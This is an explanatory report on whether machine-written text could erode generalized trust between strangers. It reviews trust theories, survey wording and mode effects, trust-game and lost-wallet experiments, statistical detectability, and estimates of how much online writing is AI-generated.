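# Could Widespread Synthetic Text Erode Trust Between Strangers?

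## What generalized trust is and how synthetic text might affect it

Generalized trust is the expectation that most people, including strangers, will not take advantage of you. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by asking people in surveys whether "most people can be trusted". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce fluent prose at almost no cost. People who have never met often have little besides each other's writing to judge each other by, so if machines write much of it, people might come to trust strangers less in general.

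Someone moving to a new city writes to an advertiser about a flat and gets a courteous, well-written reply within the hour. It mentions a drawback, the noisy tram, as well as a boiler that the owner replaced last spring, and it includes a request for a month's rent to hold the flat until a viewing. To send the money, the renter has to assume, with only the message as evidence, that a real person sent it, has a flat to let, and will return the deposit if the viewing goes badly.

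In *Trust in Society*, the sociologist Karen Cook describes Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta's distinction between two problems of trust. The primary problem is whether someone will do what I need them to do, and the secondary problem is whether I can believe the signs that they will. The flat hunter faces the secondary problem because a swindler can mention the noisy tram to imitate an honest owner. Cook also summarizes Carol Heimer's view that trust problems involve both uncertainty about the other party and vulnerability to them. A video call would reduce the flat hunter's uncertainty, while paying only after the viewing would reduce the vulnerability. Machine-written prose mainly affects the uncertainty, since the deposit is a month's rent whoever wrote the message.

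When readers have no signs to judge a writer by, they rely on a starting assumption about people. *Age-related differences in trust beliefs during middle childhood* defines general trust as the initial expectation someone holds when no cues about the particular person are available. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* similarly holds that the general tendency to trust matters most early in a relationship and less as the two people get to know each other. Writing has long been part of the concept. The psychologist Julian Rotter's much-cited definition, which *Regulatory focus and generalized trust* reproduces, describes trust as an expectancy that one can rely on the "word, promise, verbal, or written statement" of another.

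### Strangers, acquaintances and institutions

Suppose the owner turns out to be a colleague of the reader's sister, or to come from the same village. The reader may now pay without having any view about whether most people can be trusted. This is particularized trust, which is trust in people one knows or in members of one's own group. Scholars disagree about which of the two defines it, because knowing someone and sharing a group with them are different grounds for trust, even if they often coincide. Newton and Zmerli (2011), in *Three forms of trust and their association*, count both, and this report does too. Generalized trust also extends to strangers who are socially unlike the truster.

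The reader might also pay because they expect the bank to reverse a fraudulent transfer, or a court to enforce the lease. That is institutional trust, or trust in organizations such as governments, courts and news media. In *Trust and social capital*, the economist Yann Algan follows the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in defining trust as the belief that the other party will act consistently with one's expectations of positive behaviour. This definition covers both people and institutions, but the OECD's survey guidelines ask separately about most people, people one knows personally, and bodies such as the police.

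One of these forms of trust can change without the others. Newton and Zmerli argue that it is hard to imagine someone who trusts people in general but nobody in particular, while it is easy to imagine someone who trusts particular people but not people in general. Their example is the southern Italian village that Edward Banfield studied in the 1950s and called Montegrano, where people trusted their families and assumed the worst of everyone else. If people responded to synthetic text by dealing only with those they already knew, particularized trust could hold steady or even rise while generalized trust fell. Researchers who asked people only about their trust in friends and neighbours would miss that fall.

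### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how reliably people honour the trust others place in them. Cook says that failing to distinguish it from trust is perhaps the most common flaw in the literature, and credits the political theorist Russell Hardin with clearing up the confusion. For Hardin, trust is a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. I might trust you to feed my cat but not to drive my car. Whether you would actually feed the cat depends on your trustworthiness, whatever my opinion of you.

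The distinction between trust and trustworthiness changes what "erosion" means. Honest owners might go on letting real flats while readers grow too wary to answer them. Trust would then have fallen without any change in trustworthiness, and both sides would miss out on a good deal. Or swindlers might multiply while readers stay as trusting as before, and people would lose their deposits. If swindlers multiplied and readers noticed, lower trust would be correct. *Whom Can We Trust* agrees with Hardin that trustworthiness is generally good for a society but that the same can't be said of trust as such, as many people who have dealt with strangers over the internet could attest. So a fall in generalized trust is a clear loss only to the extent that it exceeds any fall in trustworthiness.

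An owner who asks a chatbot to write the reply is no less likely to return the deposit. The tool may change what the reader can infer about the owner's character without changing the character itself.

### Where trust in strangers comes from

Whether synthetic text could lower generalized trust at all depends on what produces that trust, and scholars have two main accounts.

On one account, generalized trust is a disposition that people form early in life. The political scientist Eric Uslaner, in *Trust Across the Globe and Time*, holds that people learn it from their parents and largely keep it, even if they later go through a divorce or experience crime. On this view, trusters are optimists who feel in control of their lives and dismiss bad experiences as exceptions. A truster who loses a deposit while looking for a flat, for example, concludes that one advertiser was a crook. Algan quotes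 Uslaner's description of this attitude as a "moral commandment to treat people as if they were trustworthy", which makes it closer to a value than to a prediction of how others will behave.

Stolle (2002), in *Trusting Strangers*, notes that Uslaner does count large collective experiences, such as the Watergate scandal or the civil rights movement, as influences on trust, but not daily dealings with other people. Uslaner also names economic inequality as the one "real-life" factor behind trust. Stolle reasonably asks how to distinguish events that count from those that don't. The question matters for synthetic text because people encounter it privately, in thousands of small instances, but also discuss it as a public event.

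On the rival account, generalized trust is a running summary of experience. Hardin's theory of trust between particular people is that I trust you when you have reason to take my interests into account. That reason is that you want our relationship to continue, according to a passage from his 2002 book reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. The flat hunter and the advertiser have no relationship to continue. For such cases, *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (Hardin 1992) offers a street-level account, in which people judge with whatever knowledge they have, and when they judge strangers, that knowledge comes from their dealings with others. As Stolle describes it, each new experience, good or bad, updates an overall level of trust.

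A simple rule illustrates the idea. Let *t* be a person's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a stranger will behave well. Let *x* be the outcome of the latest encounter, 1 if the stranger behaved well and 0 if not, and let *w* be the weight that the person gives to a single encounter. Then

new *t* = old *t* + *w* × (*x* − old *t*).

With *t* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.05, a lost deposit lowers the estimate to 0.57 and an honest landlord raises it to 0.62. In these terms, Uslaner claims that *w* is close to zero for adults, so ordinary encounters barely change the estimate. Hardin claims that *w* stays above zero throughout life, though early experience may weigh heavily.

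Glanville and Paxton (2007), in *How do We Learn to Trust*, also take the experiential view. They use the name "psychological propensity model" for the rival view that trust is part of a personality formed mainly in childhood. Paxton and Glanville later studied the disagreement in the laboratory in *Is Trust Rigid or Malleable*. The disagreement is still open enough that *Family background and peer victimization are associated with generalized trust* (Bürgin, Bechtiger and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions, as the "cultural" and "experiential" perspectives. A mixture is also possible, with *w* large in childhood and small afterwards.

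The two accounts imply that trust could fall at different speeds. If Hardin is right, a few bad years online could lower trust among people of every age. If Uslaner is right, adults' trust would mostly stay the same, and any decline would have to come through what parents teach their children or through a shock big enough to count as collective experience. Decline through parenting would take decades because it works by cohort replacement, in which the average changes as older generations die and younger ones with different attitudes take their place.

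Even on Hardin's account, a decline isn't inevitable. A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote the advertiser's message, pays anyway and gets the flat has had a good experience with a stranger. For *t* to fall, either more encounters must end badly or readers must count the suspicion itself as a bad experience. Stolle also objects that Hardin never quite explains how people choose what to generalize from. Someone who loses a deposit might think worse of landlords, of people who write polished messages, of everyone online, or of everyone.

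Withdrawing from dealings with strangers can also prolong distrust. Hardin observes that bad experience may lower trust and so leave a person with fewer opportunities for mutual gain. A reader who stops answering advertisements also stops finding out which ones were honest, so their low estimate of advertisers' honesty goes uncorrected.

People may also judge strangers by themselves. *Age-related differences in trust beliefs during middle childhood* cites a review that lists both this projection and past experience as sources of the starting expectation. Uslaner (2010) opens *Trust and the Good Life* with a comic strip that illustrates this. An office manager who has taken a chair from an absent colleague's unlocked office keeps a double bolt on his own door. Similarly, someone who regularly sends machine-written condolences might start to doubt the ones they receive.

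### What counts as synthetic text

Synthetic text is text that a language model has written entirely or mostly, even if a person sends it under their own name. This definition covers very different situations, which the example of the flat can illustrate.

An owner who writes poor English might draft the reply and have a chatbot correct it. The result falls outside the definition if the corrections are light, but inside it if the chatbot rebuilds every sentence. In either case, the facts, the promise and the decision to mention the tram are the owner's, so the reader may overestimate the owner's English but be right about everything else.

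Another owner might have the program write the replies, telling it to answer every enquiry politely and offer viewings on Saturday. The flat still exists, and someone is still responsible for the deposit. But this owner may never have read the enquiry, so a warm reply is not evidence that the owner is interested in the tenant. Delegating the writing may also harm the sender. *Social Media Clones* (2025) examines an advanced form of this delegation, AI "clones" that stand in for a person in social exchanges, and cites a concern from earlier research that such agents may undermine the value of social interaction and weaken people's control over their own image.

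In other cases, the account has no person behind it. Somebody set up the software, but the friendly owner with the new boiler does not exist, so Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X," has no B. Wrongly believing that the other party exists is a far more serious mistake than misjudging their prose style.

Any of these senders could be honest or dishonest. A swindler can write every word by hand, and an honest letting agency could run an account that is clearly labelled as automated. Because the same courteous paragraph could come from any of them, a reader who thinks "AI wrote this" still has to work out which kind of sender it was, and may treat the owner who wanted help with grammar as if there were no owner.

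### The erosion argument

The case that synthetic text will erode trust between strangers consists of four claims:

1. Much of the text that strangers read from one another is synthetic.
2. Readers therefore learn less about writers from their writing, or suspect them more.
3. The doubt spreads from messages to people in general.
4. People who expect less of strangers cooperate with them less.

Each link can fail separately. Synthetic text might accumulate on web pages that few people read as a stranger's word, while people keep writing their own messages about flats. Readers' beliefs about how much text is synthetic matter as much as the actual share. Synthetic text gives readers no new reason for doubt if they never suspect it, and readers who suspect it everywhere may also doubt messages that people wrote themselves.

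The claim about readers combines two effects. If polished prose merely becomes uninformative, readers ignore the polish and fall back on what they already expect of people. They then rely more on generalized trust, but nothing has lowered it. If readers instead take polish as a sign of deceit, they think worse of the writer than of a stranger who has said nothing. The erosion argument is much stronger if this suspicion is the usual response.

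Spillover, the spread of doubt from messages to people, is the step that most needs explaining. Doubt could stop at a single message, the website that carried it, or a category such as "people who use chatbots". *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025) argues that doubt can reach unrelated text by human authors and end in scepticism toward all media. But even someone who doubts all media could still think that most of the people they pass in the street are decent.

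Lower trust could reduce cooperation because, as Algan points out, no contract can cover every eventuality, so almost any exchange requires some trust. But Stolle lists devices that help wary people deal with one another, such as courts, credit bureaus and reputations. For example, a flat hunter who trusts no advertiser can still rent through an agency that holds the deposit.

The argument needs all four claims, so it can be weak even when each looks likely. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. Synthetic text could also lower trust more directly. If it makes fraud cheaper and more people lose their deposits, the updating Hardin describes would lower their trust, even if no reader ever wondered who had written the message.

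Lower trust in news or AI could be mistaken for evidence that people trust strangers less. Trust in news is a form of institutional trust, and trust in AI is a judgment about a technology. Researchers have begun to measure trust in AI with separate scales, as *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trust in institutions or in AI as coherent only where it shares important features with trust between persons, which helps explain why we use the same word for all of them. Still, a person who no longer trusts newspapers and refuses to use a chatbot may hand their phone to a stranger who needs to make a call.

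## How trust in strangers is measured

Most of what researchers know about generalized trust comes from one survey question: "Generally speaking, would you say that most people can be trusted ..." The level of trust that economists or newspapers report for a country is usually the share of respondents who say that most people can be trusted.

*How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?* (Landesvatter and Bauer, 2024) credits the question to the sociologist Morris Rosenberg, who published it in 1956. According to the social scientist Lane Kenworthy, the research organization NORC used an older, blunter version from 1948 to 1964, asking Americans whether most people can be trusted, yes or no. NORC's General Social Survey (GSS), which began in 1972, uses the longer question. Kenworthy's chart joins the two series and shows a steep fall in trust between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. Some of that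 fall could come from the new wording, because the question changed during the same period. The evidence for the later decline is stronger, because GSS interviewers kept to the same question while the trusting share fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, according to the Pew Research Center essay *Americans' Trust in One Another*.

The GSS also asks whether most people would try to take advantage of you or try to be fair, and whether they mostly try to help or look out for themselves. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2019) reports how 10,618 Americans answered similar questions in late 2018. While 52% said most people can be trusted, 58% said most people would try to take advantage of them if they got the chance. These add up to 110%, so at least one respondent in ten gave both answers. Those respondents lack generalized trust in the usual sense, even though they said most people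 can be trusted.

### Wording

Two recent Pew figures for the United States seem to conflict. In 2023–24, 34% of adults said most people can be trusted, and in February 2025, 55% did. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that trust rose sharply while chatbots spread.

The 34% comes from Pew's Religious Landscape Study, which used the standard question. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, 25,250 of its 36,908 respondents answered online, 10,733 on paper and 925 by phone. According to Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025), the 55% comes from 9,544 members of Pew's standing panel, who answered online or by phone. The panel survey changed the second answer to "most people can't be trusted". A careful person who thinks well of others agrees with both answers to the standard question, but with only the first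 answer in the panel survey.

Pew had already measured how much this matters. In early 2018 it randomly gave 6,251 people in an online survey one of five versions of the question, about 1,250 people per version. Brown and Horowitz (2019), in *Rethinking the Classic Social Trust Question Wording*, presented the results:

| Version of the question | Trusting answers | Correlation with trust in neighbours |
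|---|---|---|
| Can be trusted, or can't be too careful | 36% | 0.17 |
| Can be trusted, or cannot be trusted | 57% | 0.11 |
| Can be trusted to do the right thing, or cannot | 57% | 0.29 |
| Can trust a great deal, a fair amount, not too much, not at all | 62% (first two answers) | 0.28 |
| Scale from 0 to 10 | 41% (7 or higher), 54% (6 or higher) | 0.21 |

Changing the second answer raised measured trust by 21 points within a single survey, the same as the gap between Pew's figures of 34% and 55%. Those figures are therefore not evidence that trust rose.

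Brown and Horowitz checked validity using correlations with trust in neighbours, and the standard question did rather badly. But trust in neighbours is largely particularized trust, so a version that tracks it closely may not be measuring trust in strangers. Comparing men's and women's answers is more informative. On the standard question, 42% of men and 31% of women gave the trusting answer, but when the alternative was "cannot be trusted", 57% of men and 56% of women did. Women in this experiment seem to have been more careful than men, not more distrustful, although Pew's later surveys found women less trusting on both versions.

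Researchers studying synthetic text could mistake caution for distrust. People who read about AI scams may become more careful about paying deposits without thinking any worse of most people, and the standard question would record this as a loss of trust. *Trauma and Trust*, a study of refugees, offered "cannot be too careful", "most people cannot be trusted" and "it depends" as separate answers, but its main analysis counted all three as low trust.

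### Survey mode

Whether people answer face to face, by phone or online also affects the results. Until 2018, GSS interviewers mostly met respondents in person. The pandemic prevented a 2020 round, and in 2021 NORC moved the survey mainly to the web. The 2022 and 2024 rounds combined face-to-face interviews, web questionnaires and some phone calls.

Asking the trust question online created a problem with people who answer "it depends". Interviewers had always recorded that answer if someone volunteered it, but had never read it out. A web page must either show the option to everyone or leave it out. *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys* (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which NORC randomly assigned web respondents to one format or the other. In 2021, 38.5% of those shown two answers said most people can be trusted, compared with 17.4% of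 those also shown "it depends". In 2022 the figures were 31.6% and 16.6%.

Leaving out the "it depends" answers, as Kenworthy's chart does, would not solve the problem. In 2021, offering that option reduced trusting answers by 55% but careful ones by only 28%. Among people who still chose one of the other two answers, 28% chose the trusting one, compared with 38.5% when only those two answers were offered.

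In 2018, 33.9% of GSS respondents gave the trusting answer. The apparent decline by 2022 depends on how the question was asked. It was about 2 points among web respondents who saw two answer choices, 8 points among people who spoke to an interviewer, and 17 points among web respondents who also saw "it depends" as a choice.

The gap between interview and web respondents doesn't isolate the effect of survey mode either. Lugtig's *Comparison of ESS rounds 9 and 10* (2024) explains that in the European Social Survey, different modes attract different kinds of people, who also react differently to the mode itself. Some researchers have dealt with this by questioning the same people again in another mode soon afterwards. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* also warns that raw gaps are not true mode effects. Its preliminary review of 163 variables did not include the trust question.

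The preprint *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* weights the interview and web groups to match the same population, then compares their answers to 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024. Interview answers were closer than web answers to those of 2016–2018 on 70% of the questions, so moving a survey to the web can make it look as if opinions have changed.

Pew leaves the 2021 GSS out of its trend for this reason. NORC's *What's New in 2024* asks users of the 2021, 2022 or 2024 data to state that apparent changes may come from the new methods. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of this disruption, which complicates research on chatbots. The safest GSS comparison is probably between 2022 and 2024, because the 2024 round repeated the 2022 design.

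### Whom respondents picture

"Most people" is also vague. One respondent may picture the passengers on a bus, while another pictures their cousins and colleagues. The radius of trust is researchers' term for how wide a group the respondent has in mind.

Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?*, estimated the radius of trust in 51 countries, using a round of the World Values Survey that also asked about trust in in-groups, such as family and neighbours, and out-groups, such as people of another nationality. If answers to the standard question correlate mainly with trust in out-groups, respondents appear to have a wide range of people in mind. This was true in 41 of the 51 countries. The radius was wider in rich countries and much narrower in Confucian ones, and correcting for the radius greatly changed some countries' rankings. Huggins (2011), in *Survey*,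 quotes Welzel as saying that South Koreans, Thais and Chinese extend trust to familiar people "but not to strangers".

Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, asked half their sample about trust in "most people" and half about trust in "people in your local area", then asked everyone to describe who had come to mind. According to Landesvatter and Bauer, 42% of the answers about "most people" referred to people the respondent knew and 22% to people they did not know.

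Landesvatter and Bauer ran a similar test online with 1,500 Americans in July 2021. Asked about "most people", 31% thought of someone they knew. The figure was 13% for "a total stranger" but 30% for "people you meet for the first time", perhaps because some respondents remembered first meeting a friend. Respondents who thought of someone they knew scored 0.064 higher on a trust scale from 0 to 1. Since 31% did so, this raised the average by about 0.02.

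Within one country, the radius probably distorts the measured level of trust much less than wording does, but it could still distort a trend. If people became warier of strangers online and started to picture colleagues when they heard "most people", answers to the standard question could stay level while trust in strangers fell. But if the 0.064 applied to everyone, a complete switch to picturing acquaintances would raise the average by only about 0.04, which could hide a small decline but not a collapse.

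### The trust game

Economists often prefer to watch what people do with money. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995). Two strangers in separate rooms each receive $10. The sender may pass on any part of this sum, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much of the tripled amount to return. If the sender passes *s* and the receiver returns *r*, then

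sender's final amount = 10 − *s* + *r*

receiver's final amount = 10 + 3*s* − *r*.

Suppose the sender sends $6. The receiver gets $18 and has $28. If the receiver returns $9, the sender finishes with $13 and the receiver with $19, so both have gained. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender finishes with $4 and the receiver with $28. A purely selfish receiver would return nothing, and a sender who foresaw this would send nothing, leaving both with $10.

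Real players were more generous, and 30 of the 32 senders in the basic version sent some money. Senders gave $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so they lost slightly by trusting. Researchers usually measure trust by the amount sent and trustworthiness by the share returned.

If the survey question measures trust, people who give the trusting answer should send more money in the trust game. Edward Glaeser, David Laibson and colleagues tested this with Harvard undergraduates in *Measuring Trust* (2000). Answers to the survey question did not predict well how much senders sent, but they helped predict how much receivers returned. Questions about past behaviour, such as lending belongings to friends, were better predictors of how much senders sent.

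One explanation is that honest people expect honesty, just as Uslaner's office manager expected theft. A fall in the survey figure might then mean that people were becoming less trustworthy rather than more suspicious. But the setting was unusual in that the partners met before they played, and senders passed on about $12 of their $15 on average, which left little variation for a survey answer to predict.

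For *A Nation-Wide Laboratory* (2002), Ernst Fehr, Urs Fischbacher and colleagues added a similar game to a representative household survey in Germany. They found the reverse: survey answers about trust predicted how much people sent, but not how much they returned.

*Understanding Trust* (2013), by Paola Sapienza, Anna Toldra-Simats and Luigi Zingales, offers a way to reconcile these results. It argues that the amount sent reflects both what the sender expects to get back and the sender's own preferences, such as willingness to take risks. In the paper's experiment with business students, the standard question mostly captured the expectation, while questions about past trusting behaviour better captured the preferences.

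This finding suggests that the survey question is better suited to studying synthetic text, because the erosion argument concerns what people expect of strangers rather than how much they enjoy a gamble. The trust game also leaves out the flat hunter's doubt about whether the other party is a real person. Its players know that a real person is in the other room, except in recent versions where an AI may make the choices or advise on them.

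### Lost wallets

Researchers can also test trustworthiness outside the laboratory. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistants gave each wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, post office, museum or similar place, said they had found it in the street, and left. The wallets were transparent cases that held a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address, and nearly all held a key. Some contained no money, and others contained the local equivalent of $13.45. The team counted how many employees emailed the owner.

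Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also tested wallets containing $94.15. The reporting rate in those three countries was 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Ordinary Americans surveyed by the team had predicted that more money would mean fewer reports, so people's beliefs about strangers can be wrong even about the direction of an effect.

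The wallet experiment measured the honesty of employees at work, who may behave differently from passers-by. Counting emails may also understate honesty where people don't usually email strangers. When Yang and colleagues repeated the study in China in 2023, employees kept many wallets safe for collection without writing to the owner. Still, *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, a later paper by the original team, compared the experiment's results with international surveys and found that countries with higher generalized trust also had higher reporting rates. The survey question therefore seems to reflect real differences between countries, though this doesn't show that it would detect a small change within one country.

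Researchers can also ask people in a survey to predict such behaviour. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* uses data from a questionnaire in which respondents imagined losing a wallet containing $200 and estimated how many out of 100 finders would return it with the money. They also answered a question about finders from their own community. Unlike answers to the standard question, these estimates can be compared with what finders actually do.

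### How small a change a survey can detect

Even a perfectly worded survey can miss a small change in trust because it questions only a sample of people. Suppose trust is near 34% and a pollster surveys 3,000 people in each of two separate waves. Polls weight some respondents more than others, which makes the results less precise than those from a simple random sample of the same size. The design effect is the factor by which the variance increases. If it is 1.5, each wave provides as much information as a simple random sample of 3,000 / 1.5 = 2,000 people.

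The standard error of one wave is √(0.34 × 0.66 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0106, or about 1.06 percentage points. The difference between two waves includes sampling error from both, so its standard error is √2 × 1.06 ≈ 1.50 points. At the usual 5% level, a change is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 1.50 ≈ 2.9 points.

Synthetic text would have to change the answers of about one in eleven people who say they trust strangers before the drop counted as statistically significant. Even then, a true 3-point fall would go undetected by chance about half the time. Trust would have to fall by about 4.2 points to give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

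A design effect of 1.5 is also optimistic. Pew Research Center gives a margin of error of 0.8 points for the 36,908 people in its Religious Landscape Study, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 0.5, which implies a design effect of roughly 2.5. The margin of 1.4 points for a March 2025 survey of 9,482 people implies about 1.9. At those design effects, waves of 3,000 people could establish only changes of at least 3.3 to 3.8 points.

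Two surveys as large as the Religious Landscape Study could detect a change of about 1 percentage point. A cheaper method is to question the same people twice, which removes the chance differences between one sample and the next. Pew did this with 4,451 people in 2020 and 2025, using the "can't be trusted" version of the question, and 25% of them changed their answer. At that rate, and with a design effect of 1.5, a panel of 3,000 could detect a change of about 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 for two separate samples of that size at the same level of trust.

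### What a better indicator would need

A measure of how synthetic text affects trust should specify the kind of stranger and what is at stake. Landesvatter and Bauer tested questions that nearly do this. Their respondents rated how far they would trust a total stranger to repay a loan of $1,000, keep a damaging secret, give advice on managing money, or look after a child or other loved one. In a new item, respondents could rate how likely someone they know only through written messages would be to return a deposit of one month's rent.

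A randomly chosen half of the sample could answer the same question about a stranger they had met once in person. If trust fell only for the stranger known through messages, the doubt would be limited to written communication. If trust in both fell, the doubt might have spread to people in general, but a recession or a political crisis could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also need to ask how often respondents suspect that AI wrote the messages they receive, and check whether trust falls most among people whose suspicion has grown.

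Surveys could also ask respondents how many out of 100 rental advertisers would return a deposit. If they said 60, researchers could compare that estimate with rental platforms' records to distinguish respondents who have become too suspicious from those who have correctly noticed more fraud.

The survey should keep the standard question, with the same wording, survey mode and treatment of "it depends", because only that question can be compared with the older record. For the stranger questions, the closest thing to a baseline may be Landesvatter and Bauer's data from July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Their 1,500 respondents came from an online recruitment service and were not a random sample of Americans, but another team could recruit people in the same way and ask the same questions again. The two sets of answers would allow a before-and-after comparison of trust in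 "a total stranger", but not of trust in a stranger met only in writing, which the 2021 survey didn't ask about.

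## How much writing is synthetic and whether readers can tell

The argument that synthetic text could erode trust assumes that strangers now read a lot of it from one another, which in 2026 was true only in some places. AI wrote perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of LinkedIn posts longer than a few sentences, but only about 2% of replies on Reddit. Most readers can't tell synthetic text from human writing unaided, so their suspicion may depend less on how much text is synthetic than on how much they think is.

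### Counting documents and counting words

Researchers estimate the share of synthetic writing in two ways. They can run a detector, a program that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, on each document and count how many it flags. They can also estimate the share across a whole collection from its word frequencies. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the second method on press releases, consumer complaints and job postings.

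Suppose people use "delve" in 1 sentence per 1,000 and a language model uses it in 9. If 3 sentences per 1,000 in a collection contain the word, and α is the share that AI wrote, then

3 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 9,

so α is 25%. Real studies fit many words at once. Researchers who use this method never have to label an individual author, but they also can't tell whether a quarter of the authors used AI for everything or everyone used it for a quarter of their sentences. Their estimate will be too high if people pick up chatbots' favourite words, and too low if newer models drop them.

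Detectors make a different kind of mistake, the false positive, in which they flag a text that a person wrote. Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag the following:

| True synthetic share | Correct flags | False flags | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 13.5% |
| 40% | 3,600 | 300 | 39% |

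When the true share is 2%, the flagged share is more than three times too high, and nearly three in four of the flagged posts are human. At 40%, the same detector gets the total almost right. Researchers who know the error rates can work backwards:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words with an open detector from Pangram Labs. The detector put 23.16% of posts from June 2025 to February 2026 in its highest class, "AI-generated", along with 6.56% of posts from 2012 to 2022, which predate ChatGPT. Assuming 6.56% is the false-positive rate, the true share in the later period is about 20% if the detector catches 90% of AI-generated posts, and about 26% if it catches 70%.

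### Web pages

Error rates measured on test data can be badly wrong for real web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues set the same open detector to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, perhaps because it reacted to site templates. The team used these old pages to correct its later estimates, which cover 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

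After correction, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, a broader category than synthetic text. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8%. Growth had sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023–24 to 8.1 since January 2025.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a far lower figure for English pages, 10% in July 2026, even though Pew used the same detector and the same archive. Pew found that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues found that it caught about 72% of AI-generated English texts on one benchmark. Correcting for those error rates raises Pew's figure only to roughly 13%. The remaining gap probably reflects different cut-offs for counting a page as AI and different choices of pages, since Visokay and colleagues excluded any with less than 500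 characters of main text. The share for English pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three.

AI text is more common on new pages than on the web as a whole, which still includes pages written before 2022. Pew found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date. Pew also cites a study of the Internet Archive by Dolezal and colleagues, which found the same share among newly published websites.

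AI text is also most common on the sites where readers are most likely to meet a stranger. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many well-connected sites link to them. On the most central sites, such as those of the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. The share was 27.5% on the least central sites, which include personal sites and those of small businesses, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville.

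### Posts, reviews and formal writing

The broadest figures for social media come from Pangram itself, which sells AI detection and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The Decoder reproduced its estimates of the share of fully AI-generated posts from April to June 2026:

| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
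| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

False positives probably don't explain the high numbers. When Visokay and colleagues ran one of Pangram's commercial detectors on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, it flagged two. The sample is a bigger worry. According to PPC Land, the 1,002,627 posts were collected from people who had installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share their data. As 404 Media explains, these are posts the users scrolled past, and people who install an AI detector may not have typical feeds.

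Figures from companies that sell AI detection tools also conflict. Mind Matters' *Study* relays a WIRED report that one such company, Originality AI, judged over 54% of longer English LinkedIn posts likely to be AI-generated, using data that ended in October 2024. Pangram's figure for 2026 is 41%. Unless the share of AI-generated posts fell between those dates, the two companies must have sampled or classified posts differently.

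*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) analysed 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. It excluded short comments and counted a comment as synthetic only if its detector gave at least a 99% probability that the comment was AI-generated. AI text was marginal overall, but its monthly share peaked at up to 9% in some communities. Communities about sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, had very little. The true shares could be higher because the threshold was strict.

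Nobody has a comparable figure for Trustpilot, a site where customers review businesses. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) found that in the week after OpenAI cut prices or released new models, reviews that Trustpilot had not linked to a confirmed purchase or experience became more negative compared with verified ones. The new models accounted for the effect. The paper suggests that firms were using AI to attack competitors, but it can't show how many reviews AI wrote. Trustpilot reports flagging about 6% of reviews as fake, but that figure could include fake reviews written by people and miss genuine ones written with AI.

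Liang and colleagues attributed up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases to AI, along with about 18% in consumers' financial complaints and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. They estimated just below 10% for small firms' job postings, and *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives up to 15% for firms that are both small and young. These data end in September 2024. Growth seemed to have levelled off by then, which the paper attributes either to saturation or to models whose writing had become harder to recognize. The growth of AI text on the web later accelerated, which makes saturation a less convincing explanation, though web pages and press releases may differ.

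Employers write job postings to strangers. Applicants' replies are harder to measure because cover letters go privately to employers, so researchers can't sample them from the open web.

### People with a writing tool, and accounts without a person

These figures measure how much text is synthetic, not how many people are fake. On LinkedIn, most of the AI text seems to come from people who use a writing tool. Wu and colleagues found that the fifth of authors with the highest AI scores averaged 5.3 posts over nine months, compared with 3.9 for the fifth with the lowest. An automated account could easily post that much in a day. On Reddit, a small fraction of users often produced much of the synthetic text, and they could be either enthusiasts or automated accounts.

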